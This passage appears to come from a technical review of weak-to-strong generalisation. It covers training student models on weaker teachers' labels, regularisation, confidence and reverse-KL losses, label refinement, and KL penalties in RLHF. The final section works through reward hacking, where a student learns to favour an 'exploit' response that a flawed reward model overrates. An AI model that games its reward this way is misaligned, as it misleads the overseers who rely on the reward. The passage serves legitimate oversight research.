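In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear regression, a limited number of weak labels takes the place of a penalty or early stopping. When there are fewer labels than features, training gives the student the smallest weights that fit the labels, so it keeps only part of the teacher's weights. With m labels, the shares it keeps across directions add up to m on average, and they are larger in high-variance directions. When there are at least as many labels as features, the student copies the teacher exactly.

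The film-review calculation shows how close this is to ridge regression. Suppose one direction with variance 1 holds the signal, and 100 directions with variance 0.01 each hold the noise. With ten weak labels, the student keeps on average about 91% of the teacher's weight in the signal direction and 9% in each noise direction. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 keeps the same shares. In general, the equivalent penalty is the λ at which the fractions v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of each direction, add up to the number of labels. Here, 0.91 + 100 × 0.0909 = 10. Oliveira and Paquette use the same equation to describe how a small number of units limits a teacher.

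Training on only ten labelled inputs filters out the teacher's errors less reliably than a penalty does, because the result depends on which ten the student sees. This randomness brings the student's average error to about 0.2, compared with 0.017 for a student with unlimited labels and a penalty of 0.1.

Zeinalpour and Najafi ran simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 noisy labels. The variances fell as a power of the direction's rank, and the range of label counts that helped depended on that power and on the noise:

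| Power | Noise variance | Weak labels with which the student beat its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | about 18 or more, up to 400 |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | about 39 or more, up to 400 |
| 2.2 | 2 | one or two, and again from about 30 up to 400 |

The gain shrank toward zero as the number of labels approached 400. This result requires unequal variances. If all directions had the same variance, having few labels would reduce signal and noise equally.

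They also studied random-feature models, in which the student can be short of either labels or features. Whichever is scarcer filters out the teacher's errors, so it must be neither too scarce nor too plentiful, while the other can grow freely. For example, when features are scarcer, extra weak labels only help. But if the student has fewer labels or fewer features than there are directions carrying true signal, it always does worse than its teacher.

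So "no regularisation" in an experiment may only mean that nobody added any on purpose. With a deliberate penalty, the student can keep its lead over the teacher as weak labels accumulate. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that more labels generally help in the models with a tuned ridge penalty, where the student can improve its rate.

### Choosing the penalty without correct labels

Practitioners usually choose a penalty or a stopping point by testing the model on examples kept out of training. If those examples have only weak labels, the model that best copies the teacher scores highest. In the film-review calculation, the student with no penalty best predicts the teacher's labels on new reviews, and its error is the same as the teacher's.

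The theorems offer some alternatives, each with its own assumption:

- **Estimate the noise.** In Moniri and Hassani's ridge model with equal variances, the noise level is the only unknown in the formula for the teacher's best penalty. If several people labelled the same examples, the spread of their answers would give an estimate. A student's best penalty follows from the same quantities once the size of the true signal is known.
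- **Look for a gap in the variances.** In Medvedev and colleagues' theory, the stopping time depends on the gap between the directions that hold the signal and those that don't. Unlabelled inputs are enough to measure the variances. They can't show on which side of a gap the truth lies, and a student that ignores sarcasm results from guessing wrong.
- **Use a second teacher.** Train two teachers on separate data, train the student on the labels of one, and choose the penalty with which it best predicts the labels of the other.

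The third approach works in both halves of the film-review calculation. In the first half, the second teacher's noise is unrelated to the first's, so it adds 1 to the student's measured error at every penalty. The measured error is 2 with no penalty, 1.25 at λ = 0.01, 1.017 at 0.1 and 1.25 at 1, so it is lowest at the same penalty as the true error. In the second half, both teachers are correct about sarcasm, and the student predicts the second teacher best with no penalty.

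This all assumes that the two teachers' mistakes are unrelated and average out to zero. If both misread sarcasm in the same way, a student that copies the mistake will predict the second teacher's labels better than one that avoids it, and the comparison will favour a penalty small enough to preserve the mistake. Two models pretrained on the same text, or two people with the same training, may well share such mistakes.

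## Do restricted training methods help real language models?

Fine-tuning normally changes every weight in a language model. Developers have several standard ways to limit these changes, and most resemble a restriction or penalty from the theorems. Burns and colleagues tried a range of these methods on the GPT-4 family in 2023, and none reliably beat plain fine-tuning on the weak labels.

### What each method limits

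Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces that matrix with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and developers usually keep it small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536. With rank 1, the correction measures the layer's input along a single direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. Each further unit of rank adds one more such pair.

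The other methods are simpler:

- **Linear probe.** The network stays frozen, and training fits only a linear classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes for each input.
- **LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning).** Training first fits a probe and then updates all the layers. Starting from a sensible classifier avoids large early corrections that can damage the pretrained features.
- **Weight decay.** Each training step also shrinks the weights slightly toward zero. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as a ridge penalty.
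- **Dropout.** Each step switches off a random share of the network's units, so the student can't depend too heavily on any one of them.
- **Weight averaging.** The final model uses a running average of the weights over many steps, which smooths out random fluctuations.

In the 2023 tests, LoRA didn't help at any rank the team tried. LP-FT and weight averaging did no better than plain fine-tuning, and stronger weight decay and dropout made no significant difference. The team also had the student rephrase each input and penalised differences between its answers to the two versions, which resembles the robustness condition in Lang and colleagues' theorem. That didn't help either on the datasets they chose.

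The tests were preliminary, and the team did not fully tune the methods. LoRA is easy to mistune because it needs a different learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, than full fine-tuning does. The *lora primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, says the right rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning and warns that people often forget to raise it.

The baseline, plain fine-tuning, was also fairly restrained. On the language tasks, it made only two passes through the data and used early stopping based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. Its classifier started from the pretrained model's output weights for "0" and "1", so LP-FT may have had little early damage to prevent.

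### What frozen features leave out

A linear probe is the closest match to the student in the projection theorem. The theorem requires that some linear head on the frozen features gives the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a subset of the language tasks. Even with correct labels, freezing the features lowered average accuracy by ten points, from 82% for fine-tuned models to 72% for probes. Probes trained on weak labels did even worse.

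Probes could still outperform their teachers. When both teacher and student were probes on frozen models, the results followed much the same pattern as with fine-tuning, though accuracy was lower. The team found probes useful mainly for trying out ideas quickly.

In a third test, the team fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained a new probe on its activations with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, closing six of the ten points between the first two results, and clearly outperformed the fine-tuned student's own answers. So fine-tuning on flawed labels made the truth easier to find in the student's activations, even though its answers still contained some of the teacher's mistakes. The test was only a measurement, because a real supervisor would not have the correct labels needed to train the probe. Burns and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on weak labels and then looking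 for a simpler, probe-based way to extract the concept.

A student with frozen features can't improve them by training on the teacher's outputs. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed how this training could improve features in a two-layer network. In their model, pretraining has identified an s-dimensional subspace containing the feature that a task depends on, but not the feature's direction within it. Training on the teacher's outputs then turns many of the student's neurons toward that direction. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about s^(3/2) examples, so 1,000 would be enough for a 100-dimensional subspace even if the inputs had 10,000 dimensions. The features for other tasks remain largely intact if those tasks have enough neurons of their own.

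The theorem assumes that the teacher's direction is already nearly right, and it doesn't guarantee that the student's direction will be any closer to the right one. It explains how weak labels can elicit a feature, but not why the student would be more accurate than the teacher.

### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

Stopping training at the right moment made a clearer difference than any of these restrictions. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often peaked within the first epoch, or pass through the data, when the student was seeing each example for the first time. The student must therefore have been learning the teacher's systematic errors, which carry over to new examples, rather than memorising repeated examples as in ordinary overfitting.

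To measure how much this cost, Burns and colleagues tested students against the correct labels throughout training and picked the best point:

| Task | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping by correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | the end of training | about 15 percentage points |
| Language tasks | stopping by weak labels | about 10 percentage points |
| Reward modelling | the end of training | about 5 percentage points |

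Stopping by weak labels captured only about a third of the possible gain on the language tasks. Estimates of the possible gain may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test results is partly luck. They show how much a better stopping rule could add, but a supervisor without correct labels has no way to find the best stopping point.

Longer training can remove the student's advantage altogether. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

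teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

where D is the misfit measured by KL divergence and C is a constant. The gain over the teacher can't exceed C√D, and training on weak labels reduces D.

They tested this on pairs of chatbot replies, where the model had to pick the more harmless one. Pythia-70M taught models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the smallest GPT-2 taught the larger GPT-2 models. With more epochs, the larger students' accuracy fell toward their teachers'. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, ended up below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. The students' confidence also came to match their accuracy better, as the small teachers' did.

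The models are small and old, and each student had only about 4,000 weak labels. GPT-2-XL may also have memorised individual labels because it trained for many epochs on so few examples, so the teacher's systematic errors may not explain the whole drop.

### Open models and mathematics

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. They excluded four of the 25 datasets because every model scored almost perfectly on them. On the other 21, the student always outperformed its teacher. They trained every student with rank-8 LoRA and stopped training early based on its score on held-out weak labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs under both restrictions, but the experiment doesn't show whether either one contributed to it.

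The group then tried to make the student rely more on what it had learned in pretraining. They used the weak labels to fit two kinds of probe to activations from Llama's middle layer. One was a linear classifier with a ridge penalty, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which based its answer on the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. A larger penalty or more neighbours gives the student's existing representations more influence over the result.

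EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- as the final classifier;
- to find the examples where the weak label looked most doubtful, usually a tenth of the data, and drop them before training the student;
- to replace all the weak labels with the probe's predictions.

Each approach did worse overall than training the student on the original labels, though the probes occasionally did better on individual datasets. On most datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the number of neighbours rose above 50, so a stronger preference for the existing representations usually removed more signal than error.

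EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expected that many more rounds could lead to whatever function the student learns most easily, whether or not it was related to the task. Changes to the loss function, including the confidence loss, also gave no convincing gain at this model size.

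EleutherAI concluded that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but cautioned that larger models might behave differently. In mathematics, however, plain training left much of the student's knowledge unused. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the student recovered only 7% of the gap on grade-school word problems.

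The team then had the teacher answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. The same student, trained on the most common answers to these questions, recovered 99% of the gap, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. On a harder set of competition problems, the share of the gap recovered rose from 36% to 113%, so the student outperformed a copy trained on the correct solutions. The improvement came from cleaner labels, and the team added no new limit on the student.

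Filtering can also hurt the student, because the questions a teacher answers inconsistently tend to be the hard ones. As Shi and colleagues tightened the filter, the average difficulty of the remaining competition problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Beyond a certain point, the student got worse. They recovered some of the loss by having the trained student answer the discarded questions and adding its consistent answers to the training data.

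Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar idea on yes-or-no questions and chess. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The type of answer may explain some of the difference. Ten failed attempts at a word problem will often produce several different numbers, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong. A teacher that misreads a yes-or-no question can easily give the same wrong answer ten times. This can also happen in mathematics if the teacher misreads the problem the same way each time.

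### Why the restrictions missed the teacher's errors

The students in the 2023 experiment, especially the larger ones, were already poor at copying their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues noted that regularisation could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well, as future models may do with human labels. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence about whether these methods would help such students.

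But the students improved when training was stopped at a better point, which shows that they had learned some of the teacher's errors despite the restrictions. Weight decay can weaken useful pretrained features along with the teacher's mistakes. Weight averaging removes random fluctuations, but if the whole training run drifts toward the teacher's errors, the average does too. Dropout discourages reliance on single units, but a language model may represent a pattern across many units.

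LoRA limits how many directions the student can change, but a systematic error may require changing very few. Suppose the teacher misreads double negatives and the student already has a direction in its activations that detects them. A rank-1 update can use this direction to reverse the student's judgement of those sentences, copying the teacher's mistake. If the right answers require changes in twenty directions, a rank below twenty will prevent the student from learning them fully, even though rank 1 is enough to learn the error.

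LoRA's low rank may not even restrict learning much. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes conditions in which LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning, and finds that it does so in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. LoRA can save computing power, but its low rank alone can't be relied on to stop a model from learning its teacher's mistakes.

The case that LoRA protects against label errors is stronger when the errors are random. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proved that a rank-r correction to one matrix can't fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds r(d + k − r). For rank 8 and the matrix with 4,096 rows, that is about 65,000 examples. A language model has many such matrices, so its total capacity may be far larger than the number of labels in a typical dataset. Random errors use up this capacity because the model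 has to learn each one separately, whereas it can reproduce thousands of systematic errors by learning a single rule.

Steele trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify news by topic after changing some of the labels at random. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the noisy labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close even when 40% were wrong. The model learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. With 30% of labels wrong, the best rank was about 8.

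Even for random errors, Steele's theory calls for only a small change in rank. It models the student's expected error as the sum of three terms, ignoring constants:

r^(−2α) + rd/n + ηrd/n

The first term is the part of the truth that a low rank misses, and a larger α means fewer directions are enough. The second comes from having only n examples, and the third from the share η of labels that are wrong. With α = 1, the rank that minimises the sum is proportional to (1 + η)^(−1/3), so going from no wrong labels to 40% wrong lowers the best rank by only about 11%. Steele left input-dependent errors, the kind a trained teacher makes, to future work.

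## What happens when the student is pulled toward its own predictions?

LoRA, weight decay and dropout limit how the student's weights can change. Burns and colleagues had more success changing the labels. Their confidence loss trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers, so the student can keep an answer that differs from the weak label. KL penalties in reinforcement learning usually have a fixed reference model, but here the reference is the student itself, which changes as it learns.

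### The confidence loss

Take a yes-or-no question. Let w be the weak label, meaning the teacher's probability of "yes", and let s be the student's probability of "yes". Let ŝ be the student's prediction after rounding, so ŝ is 1 if s is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(w, s) + α × CE(ŝ, s)

where α sets the weight of the student's own answer. CE is the cross-entropy between a target p and the student's prediction:

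CE(p, s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

It is lowest when s equals p. Because the target enters only as a multiplier, the two terms combine into one:

loss = CE((1 − α)w + αŝ, s)

The student therefore trains on a single target, a mixture of the weak label and its own rounded answer.

Suppose α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5 and the weak label is 0.3. If a student predicts 0.8, its prediction rounds to 1 and its target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. If it predicts 0.4, its prediction rounds to 0 and its target is 0.075. The weak label alone would pull both predictions to 0.3. The confidence loss instead moves the first up slightly and the second down a long way, so each moves further toward the side the student already favours, whether or not that side is right.

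This depends on the rounding. If the target used the student's unrounded prediction of 0.8, it would be 0.675, which is closer to the weak label than 0.8 is. Each training step would then move the student's prediction toward the weak label, so the method would only slow the student's copying of its teacher.

The size of α matters too. With a threshold of 0.5 and α at 0.5 or more, a weak label can't move the target across the threshold from the student's prediction, however confident the teacher is. With α at 0.2, the student at 0.8 gets a target of 0.44, which is on the teacher's side. At that setting, when the teacher disagrees, the target stays on the student's side only if the weak label is between 0.375 and 0.625.

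Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This warm-up gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels, because its answers mean little before then. With a maximum of 0.75, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. By then the student has already learned from its teacher, so the predictions that the loss amplifies may include some of the teacher's errors.

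### The assumption of balanced classes

In the 2023 experiments, the team set the threshold separately for each batch of training examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. Suppose a batch of four has predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would round them all to "yes" and push the student toward answering "yes" to everything. The balanced threshold rounds the last two to "no", even though both are above 0.5.

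This rule gives the student information about the correct answers that does not come from the weak labels. That information was accurate in these experiments because the team had balanced the datasets. If only eight of the 32 examples in a batch were truly "yes", the rule would still round 16 to "yes", and at least eight of those would be wrong. Even with a balanced dataset, a random batch of 32 misses an even split by about two examples on average.

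Balancing made little or no difference for most tasks and model pairs, but helped significantly in a few. Simpler losses that only pushed predictions away from 0.5 gave poor results without balancing, or when one class was much more common. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the class shares from the teacher's predictions. A teacher that predicts "yes" too often would then pass that error on. Balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't extend easily to free text.

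### Results from 2023 and after

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than its training labels. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less. When the gap between teacher and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to make that choice would have added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

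Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also didn't help on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

Later tests on open models gave mixed results. In EleutherAI's replication with an 8-billion-parameter student, the confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. EleutherAI estimated that its two models were in a size range where the loss had also shown little effect in the 2023 results.

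In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a larger student, Qwen-14B, with two teachers. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a passage (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent, including for reverse KL, a loss explained below.

| Task | Teacher model | Teacher | Plain training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
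|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 |

The confidence loss helped most on SciQ with the GPT-2 teacher, where plain training had already put the student 13 points ahead of its teacher. On BoolQ with the same teacher, plain training put the student only one point ahead, and the confidence loss took it below its teacher. The student could do the task, since it reached 89.9% with correct labels. GPT-2's labels probably taught it the task poorly, so that the loss reinforced its wrong answers. With the better teacher, the confidence loss helped on BoolQ.

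### Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence

KL divergence gives a different result depending on which distribution comes first. With the teacher's probabilities w_i and the student's s_i for each possible answer i, the two versions are

forward: KL(W‖S) = Σ w_i log(w_i / s_i)

reverse: KL(S‖W) = Σ s_i log(s_i / w_i)

Ordinary cross-entropy training on weak labels minimises the forward version, which weights each term by the teacher's probabilities. The loss is therefore large if the student gives almost no probability to an answer that the teacher rated as possible. The reverse version uses the student's own probabilities as weights, so the loss is large when the student favours an answer that the teacher rated as unlikely, but ignoring one of the teacher's alternatives adds little to it.

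Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, illustrate the difference between forward and reverse KL with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can represent only one. Forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks and the unlikely region between them. Reverse KL places the student's curve on one peak. The choice matters only because this student can't match the teacher exactly. If it could, it would copy the teacher under either one.

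A yes-or-no question has no second peak for the student to ignore, but switching from forward to reverse KL still changes which labels count most. Suppose the student must give the same probability of "yes" for three paraphrases of a question, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.99, 0.3 and 0.1. Forward KL leads the student to their average, 0.46, so it answers "no". Reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.63, so the student answers "yes" because the teacher's one confident label outweighs the two less confident ones. This helps if the teacher is usually right when it is confident, but hurts if it is often confident when it is wrong. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the teacher's biases.

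A related loss, reverse cross-entropy, is reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. Minimising this loss pushes the student to be certain. In the example, it would push the student's prediction all the way to 1.

Both reverse losses also make it harder for a weak label to change a confident student's prediction. The next table shows how strongly a weak label of 0.3 pulls on a student that leans toward "yes", measured as the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds.

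| Student's probability of "yes" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The forward loss pulls the student toward the teacher's answer most strongly when the student disagrees most confidently, while under the reverse losses that pull almost disappears in the same case. But unlike the confidence loss, the reverse losses always pull toward the teacher's answer, so a student that trains on the question for long enough will still end up with that answer.

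### What reverse KL guarantees

Yao and colleagues proved a version of the projection theorem for reverse KL, under the same two conditions. With T for the truth, it gives

KL(T‖S) ≤ KL(T‖W) − KL(S‖W)

The guaranteed gain is again the misfit, KL(S‖W). The proof needs the reverse loss because training then picks the reachable S with the smallest KL(S‖W). If the reachable set is convex, this S satisfies KL(T‖W) ≥ KL(T‖S) + KL(S‖W) for every reachable T, so KL(T‖S) is smaller than KL(T‖W) by at least the misfit. Ordinary training minimises KL(W‖S), which doesn't ensure this inequality. As with the original theorem, a second version relaxes the assumptions but adds error terms.

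Yao and colleagues present the theorem as a result about training only the last layer of a well-pretrained model, but it doesn't strictly cover a standard classifier because of the convexity problem that Mulgund and Pabbaraju worked around.

Yao and colleagues again had GPT-2 and Pythia models pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies and, in a second task, the more helpful one. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL did better than forward KL in all 12 combinations of task, teacher and student, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12, about what chance would give. Yao and colleagues suggest that the more capable Pythia teachers gave less noisy labels, which left less to correct.

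In Lang, Huang and Li's results, reverse KL is more consistent than the confidence loss, but its gains are smaller. Reverse KL improved on plain training in all six rows of their table, by between 0.4 and 2.1 points, while the confidence loss ranged from a gain of 4.3 points to a loss of 3.7.

### Combining the losses

Yao and colleagues also replaced the first term of the confidence loss with reverse cross-entropy. With GPT-2 models on the harmlessness task, this consistently did better than the original form. They set α to only 0.2 because their small batches made the balancing rule noisy.

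Xu and colleagues tested the effect of an unsure teacher by moving every weak label toward 0.5 while keeping it on the same side, so that a label of 0.9 could become 0.5004. This left the number of correct labels unchanged, so the test isolates the effect of low confidence. Ordinary cross-entropy then trains the student to predict values close to 0.5, and accuracy fell quickly. Reverse cross-entropy still pushes the student toward the favoured side, and accuracy stayed high. However, a real teacher that is unsure is usually also wrong more often, and reverse cross-entropy would push the student just as firmly toward those wrong answers.

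They then tried two ways of combining the losses. One used reverse cross-entropy for the least confident 5% to 30% of the weak labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. The other added the two losses together with fixed weights. Across 12 pairings of task and models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, one of the two combinations always had the best score or tied for it:

| Task | Gain of the better combination over ordinary cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy alone | Confidence loss |
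|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.05 to 0.9 points | worse in 5 of 6 pairings | worse in 5 of 6 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 to 3.2 points | better in all 6 | better in all 6 |

Xu and colleagues reported the best result from several settings for each combination and for the confidence loss, but ordinary cross-entropy had no such settings. Picking the best result could explain gains of a few tenths of a point, but probably not the gains of about three points that two Qwen-14B students made on helpfulness.

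Reverse cross-entropy alone did badly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. With AlexNet as the teacher, one student scored 45% instead of 62%, and another 55% instead of 67%. The combined losses did at least as well as the ordinary loss on ImageNet. With so many classes, the correct answer is often one of the teacher's less likely alternatives, so a loss that lowers the student's probabilities for those alternatives can suppress correct answers as well as noise.

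### Letting the student rewrite the labels

All these losses still train the student on the teacher's labels, which can fail, as noted earlier, when both the labels and the student's starting point are biased. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, calculated how much error remains. In their linear model, training with a pull of strength η toward the starting point gives an average error of at least

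(1/(1 + η))² × teacher's error + (η/(1 + η))² × starting error

plus a further term that is never negative. With η = 1 and both errors equal to 1, this is at least 0.5. A stronger pull only replaces the teacher's error with the student's own.

Their alternative, label refinement, uses the weak labels only to show the student what kind of answer the teacher wants:

1. Put several questions with the teacher's answers into the student's prompt.
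2. Add a new question and have the student answer it.
3. Repeat this for the rest of the training questions.
4. Fine-tune the student on its own new answers.

In one experiment, a small teacher model, Falcon-7B, was supposed to make the student, GPT-3.5, talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, which had seen other answers of this kind in its prompt, also answered in pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman.

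The theory treats the student as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and the prompt examples as evidence about which concept the teacher is demonstrating. The risk that the student picks the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the teacher is weaker. The proof assumes that the student already has the right concept and that the teacher's errors don't resemble any of the others. A student that also has a concept for "pirates who get film facts wrong" might reasonably infer that one instead. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* also covers a version in which the student is given a single weak label and revises it.

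Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two methods from the 2023 paper. One was bootstrapping, in which the teacher trains a mid-sized model that then trains the student. The other was a stand-in for the confidence loss, because they couldn't change the loss function of OpenAI's models. They trained the student on every question twice, once with the teacher's answer and once with its own. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. These are the scores of GPT-4o-mini as the student on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, with Llama 2 7B as the teacher:

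| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.9 | 2.4 |

Training on the student's own answers protected the student's knowledge but kept it from learning most of the teacher's style, which was all the teacher had to teach. With bootstrapping, the student learned both the style and the teacher's errors.

In mathematics, training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on the weak supervisor's answers often made it worse, while training it on refined answers improved it. The newer GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers.

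Somerstep and colleagues conclude that a student should count as a success only if it beats its own performance before fine-tuning as well as its teacher's. This matters especially for methods that pull a student toward its own predictions, since a student that ignores the teacher can still have a high PGR. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students of much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

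### When should the student overrule the teacher?

The confidence loss keeps the answers the student favours, the reverse losses move the student toward the teacher's answers only slowly where the student is confident, and refinement takes all the content from the student. All three need the student's initial answers to be right more often than the teacher's where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the student is right on 14 of the 20, keeping its answers gives 8 more correct answers than copying the teacher. If it is right on only 6, keeping its answers gives 8 fewer.

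The student's confidence after training doesn't show which case applies. In the example with α = 0.75, the confidence loss drives the student toward 0.825 or 0.075, so it ends up fairly confident either way. A developer who can get trusted answers to a sample of the disagreements can check directly. About 40 answers would usually be enough to distinguish a student that is right on 70% of the disagreements from one that is right on half. EleutherAI likewise concludes that checking requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

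When no trusted answers are available, the remaining option is to learn from other tasks when to trust the student or the teacher. Lang, Huang and Li used a different dataset with correct labels to train the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. On the target task, the student trained on its own answer if it put the chance of being correct above 80%, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. This method did better than the confidence loss and reverse KL in all six of their comparisons. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.2% for the confidence loss.

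Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead judge the teacher, using a small network trained to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They trained the network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, then used it to select the weak labels it rated most likely to be correct on five other multiple-choice datasets. In five of eight pairings, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct ones. One did significantly better and two did worse. OLMo2-13B, for example, scored 73.8% with no further training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the selected ones and 81.2% after training on correct labels.

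These predictors carry over best between tasks of the same kind. Lang, Huang and Li report that theirs also generalised from science questions to reading comprehension and mathematics. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues' network became less reliable when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Both methods also need to learn from some tasks with known answers, and they help on a new task only if the signs of a correct answer are similar.

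## Does a penalty for leaving a reference model protect against a flawed reward?

A student that imitates labels usually makes its teacher's mistakes no more often than the teacher does, but reinforcement learning from human feedback can make those mistakes far more common. In this method, a reward model learns from the weak supervisor's judgements to predict which responses people prefer, and the student then learns to produce the responses that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, the student may end up giving it most of the time. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists this as an open problem.

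The usual protection against a flawed reward is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the student as it was before this stage of training. Most implementations in 2026 use this penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(student‖reference)

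where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse form of KL, which averages log(student/reference) over the student's own responses. If the student always gives a response that the reference gives once in 1,000 times, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(student(y)/reference(y)) must be the same for every response y, where r(y) is its reward. Solving for the student's probability gives

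student(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a good one 60% of the time, an acceptable one 39.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 10, and the exploit's reward is high only because of an error in the reward model.

| β | Good (reward 1) | Acceptable (reward 0) | Exploit (reward 10) |
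|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 35.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.5 | 66.4% | 29.6% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 1.7% | 91.6% |

At β = 5, the penalty keeps the probability of the exploit below 1%, but raises that of the good response by only about four percentage points. No value of β raises the good response much above 66%. If the reward model had correctly given the exploit a reward of 0, β = 1 would have raised the good response to 80%.

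The protection also depends on how rarely the reference produces the exploit. If the reference produced the exploit once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, the student would produce it only 1% of the time at β = 1, and the good response 79% of the time.

### Over-optimisation

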